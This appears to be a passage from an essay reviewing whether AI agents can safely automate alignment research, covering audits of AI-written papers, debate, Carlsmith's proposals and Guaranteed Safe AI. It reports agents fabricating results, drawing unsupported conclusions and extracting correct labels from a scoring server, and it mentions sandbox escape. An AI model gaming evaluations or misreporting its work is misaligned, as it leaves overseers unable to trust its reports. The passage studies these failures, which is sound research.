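Ten more studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the second term alone keeps the risk at 10%. But a single study that favors safety 2 to 1 without relying on the assumption would cut the risk to about 5%.

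The 20% chance that the assumption is false is hard to estimate, and good results can raise it. Suppose it was 20% before the studies began. If the assumption is true, each study comes out favorable 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for an unsafe one. If it is false, every study comes out favorable whatever the model is like. Ten favorable results in a row are much more likely if the assumption is false, so they raise the chance that it is false from 20% to about 82%. The risk that the model is unsafe is then about 41%.

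Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of why models behave as they do. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as reliance on the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others may become obvious only when they fail. If many papers assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, they all lose their value once a model can. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

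Lean had a small version of this problem when the lean4lean kernel turned out to share a bug with the official kernel, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### What logs, better models and debate can do

Fixed benchmarks make some of these tasks easier to supervise, but only for failures that somebody has already identified.

Code and logs help reviewers detect fabrication. Tang and colleagues report that when experts reviewed FARS papers with access to both, 44% of their reviews described at least one integrity problem, and 21 of the 282 mentioned fabricated results. Meng and colleagues describe an AI-written paper that seemed coherent, with its own evaluation protocol and controlled comparisons against a baseline. When they ran the official evaluation, it crashed because the submitted code did not produce a valid solution.

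Even with this evidence, an audit's result can depend heavily on the judge. On the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and an AI judge passed 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge re-grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric, and the second judge passed twice as many of those 30 as the first had. Their program for tracing numbers was more dependable. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of the claims in the sample.

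Chen and colleagues found in their audit of 144 papers that newer systems fabricate less. This trend will probably continue, and it removes one source of error from safety research. It does not prevent conclusions that do not follow, which persisted in the Opus agents' papers.

Developers may be able to improve agents' judgment indirectly, by training them on tasks with known answers and relying on the skill to generalize. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the tests. If a model can pass them while being dishonest, the agent may learn what passes the tests but little about honesty. There is little evidence on whether such skills generalize, but strong models' near-chance scores on TASTE are not encouraging.

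Another approach is to split a hard judgment into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the point that would settle their disagreement. This suits deductive arguments, where one false step refutes the whole. In a safety assessment, the final point might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new one, and experts could still disagree about that. The answers would also be probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods cannot combine them properly. Debate would still be useful if each smaller question were easier than the original. It is not yet known whether this is true of alignment research, but researchers can test it.

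### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, with help from new experiments or mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions.

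He argues that developers should automate empirical alignment research first. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and experiments on AI models are unusually convenient because researchers can look inside the models and run tests at computer speed. The agents could then do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate conceptual research.

Carlsmith suggests several experiments of this kind. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people find them. To study generalization, they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems nobody can grade.

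He does not think experiments are enough. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. Mistakes there can also do more harm than mistakes in capabilities work, where a developer whose training run fails can usually try again. One reader commented on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with "potentially faulty human judgement".

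The studies since then support Carlsmith's view that agents can do much of the experimental work, but they also suggest that his category of normal science is too broad. Most of the machine-learning papers in the audits fall into that category, and newer agents still drew conclusions their experiments did not support. Agents seem to be much worse at interpreting experiments than at running them. Carlsmith anticipates part of the difficulty when he notes that people can often assume a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may have less reason to assume this about an AI.

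His order still makes sense because the experiments he proposes have known answers, so a mistaken claim that debate works would be much easier to catch than a mistake in a safety assessment. The answers would need better protection than in the weak-to-strong experiment, where agents extracted some of the correct labels from the scoring server. Even if debate worked well on planted mistakes or string theory, someone would still have to judge whether it would work on a question about a more capable AI.

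### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious response is to build a checker for safety itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

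Suppose an AI controls a chemical plant. The world model might predict a tank's temperature after each action, and the specification might require the tank to stay below 50 degrees. The verifier would approve an action only if it could prove the tank would stay below that limit. The AI could remain a black box, because the verifier can check its proposed actions without analyzing its weights.

The verifier does the same job as Lean's kernel and has the same limitation. It cannot check whether the specification is what people wanted or whether the plant behaves as the world model predicts.

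Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, one would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what might happen to people who follow the advice. Proving a weaker rule, that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. Their most ambitious level of specification encodes everything people might want in every situation.

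They also give a formula for how safe a verified plan is when the world model is imperfect. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One way to limit the risk is to approve an AI for a short period and switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the approval. But the formula is useful only if somebody can estimate ε, which the proof does not provide.

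Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof can apply only to a simplified picture of the world. The guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, covered how its software would run, not whether the lander would touch down safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also objects that the weights of even a small AI model are far too large to verify, but this objection does not rule out a verifier that checks only the AI's actions.

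Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It doesn't have to predict the tank's temperature if it correctly establishes that the temperature will stay below 50. A monitor can compare the model with reality while the system runs, and switch control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. She and Dalrymple's team point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit.

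This is a good defense of the approach as one method among several. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticize, and a cautious world model needs less detail. But "the temperature will stay below 50" is still a claim about a real plant that people have to establish by measurement and engineering judgment. Ammann's example of a useful approximation is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error had no proven limit. Misjudging the rubber loses the robot a point, but a failure in a power grid could be much more serious. The monitor helps only if it measures the right things and the backup has time to act.

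AI systems also have trouble writing specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a specification with the wrong meaning may give false assurance, as many formal statements in the Lean benchmarks did.

Dalrymple's research program, funded by the British government research agency ARIA, has since scaled back its AI safety goals and broadened its work on software. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that it no longer seemed worth paying teams to build specialized systems. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The program moved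 £18 million toward tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the program aims to help people audit them.

The new focus better matches what AI can already do. It is much easier to specify which messages a firewall should block than which advice is harmful. Verified software could make it harder for a misaligned AI to break out of its sandbox, even if nobody can prove that the AI itself is safe.

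### Predictions

For systems like those of late 2026 and their near successors, the cases point to some fairly specific predictions:

- When an AI proves a theorem about alignment in Lean, the serious objections will be to its definitions. With Erdős problem 124, too, the trouble was in the statement and not the proof.
- Agents will keep improving scores for known failures, and the gains will often shrink in audits that nobody used to choose the method. Sometimes the two will move in opposite directions, as in the search for novel ways to reduce sycophancy.
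- Invented numbers will become rare in alignment papers by systems with complete logs, but unsupported conclusions will remain common. FARS's papers already fit this pattern.
- AI reviewers who see only the paper will continue to miss many mismatches between text and code, as they did at Agents4Science. This should improve quickly wherever reviewers can read and run the code.
- Safety assessments by AI agents will disclose serious weaknesses and still reach conclusions that those weaknesses undermine. One of the Opus agents did much the same in its paper on prior-fitted networks.
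- Running more copies of the same agent will add less independent evidence than the number of copies suggests. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment soon converged on a few ideas unless people gave them different starting directions.
- Attackers will get past formally verified safeguards mostly through the unverified software around them. Both bugs that the fuzzing of the verified zlib exposed were in such software.
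- If an AI-assisted safety assessment turns out to be badly wrong, the cause is more likely to be a bad inference or a shared assumption than an invented result. The closest case so far is, again, the paper on prior-fitted networks.
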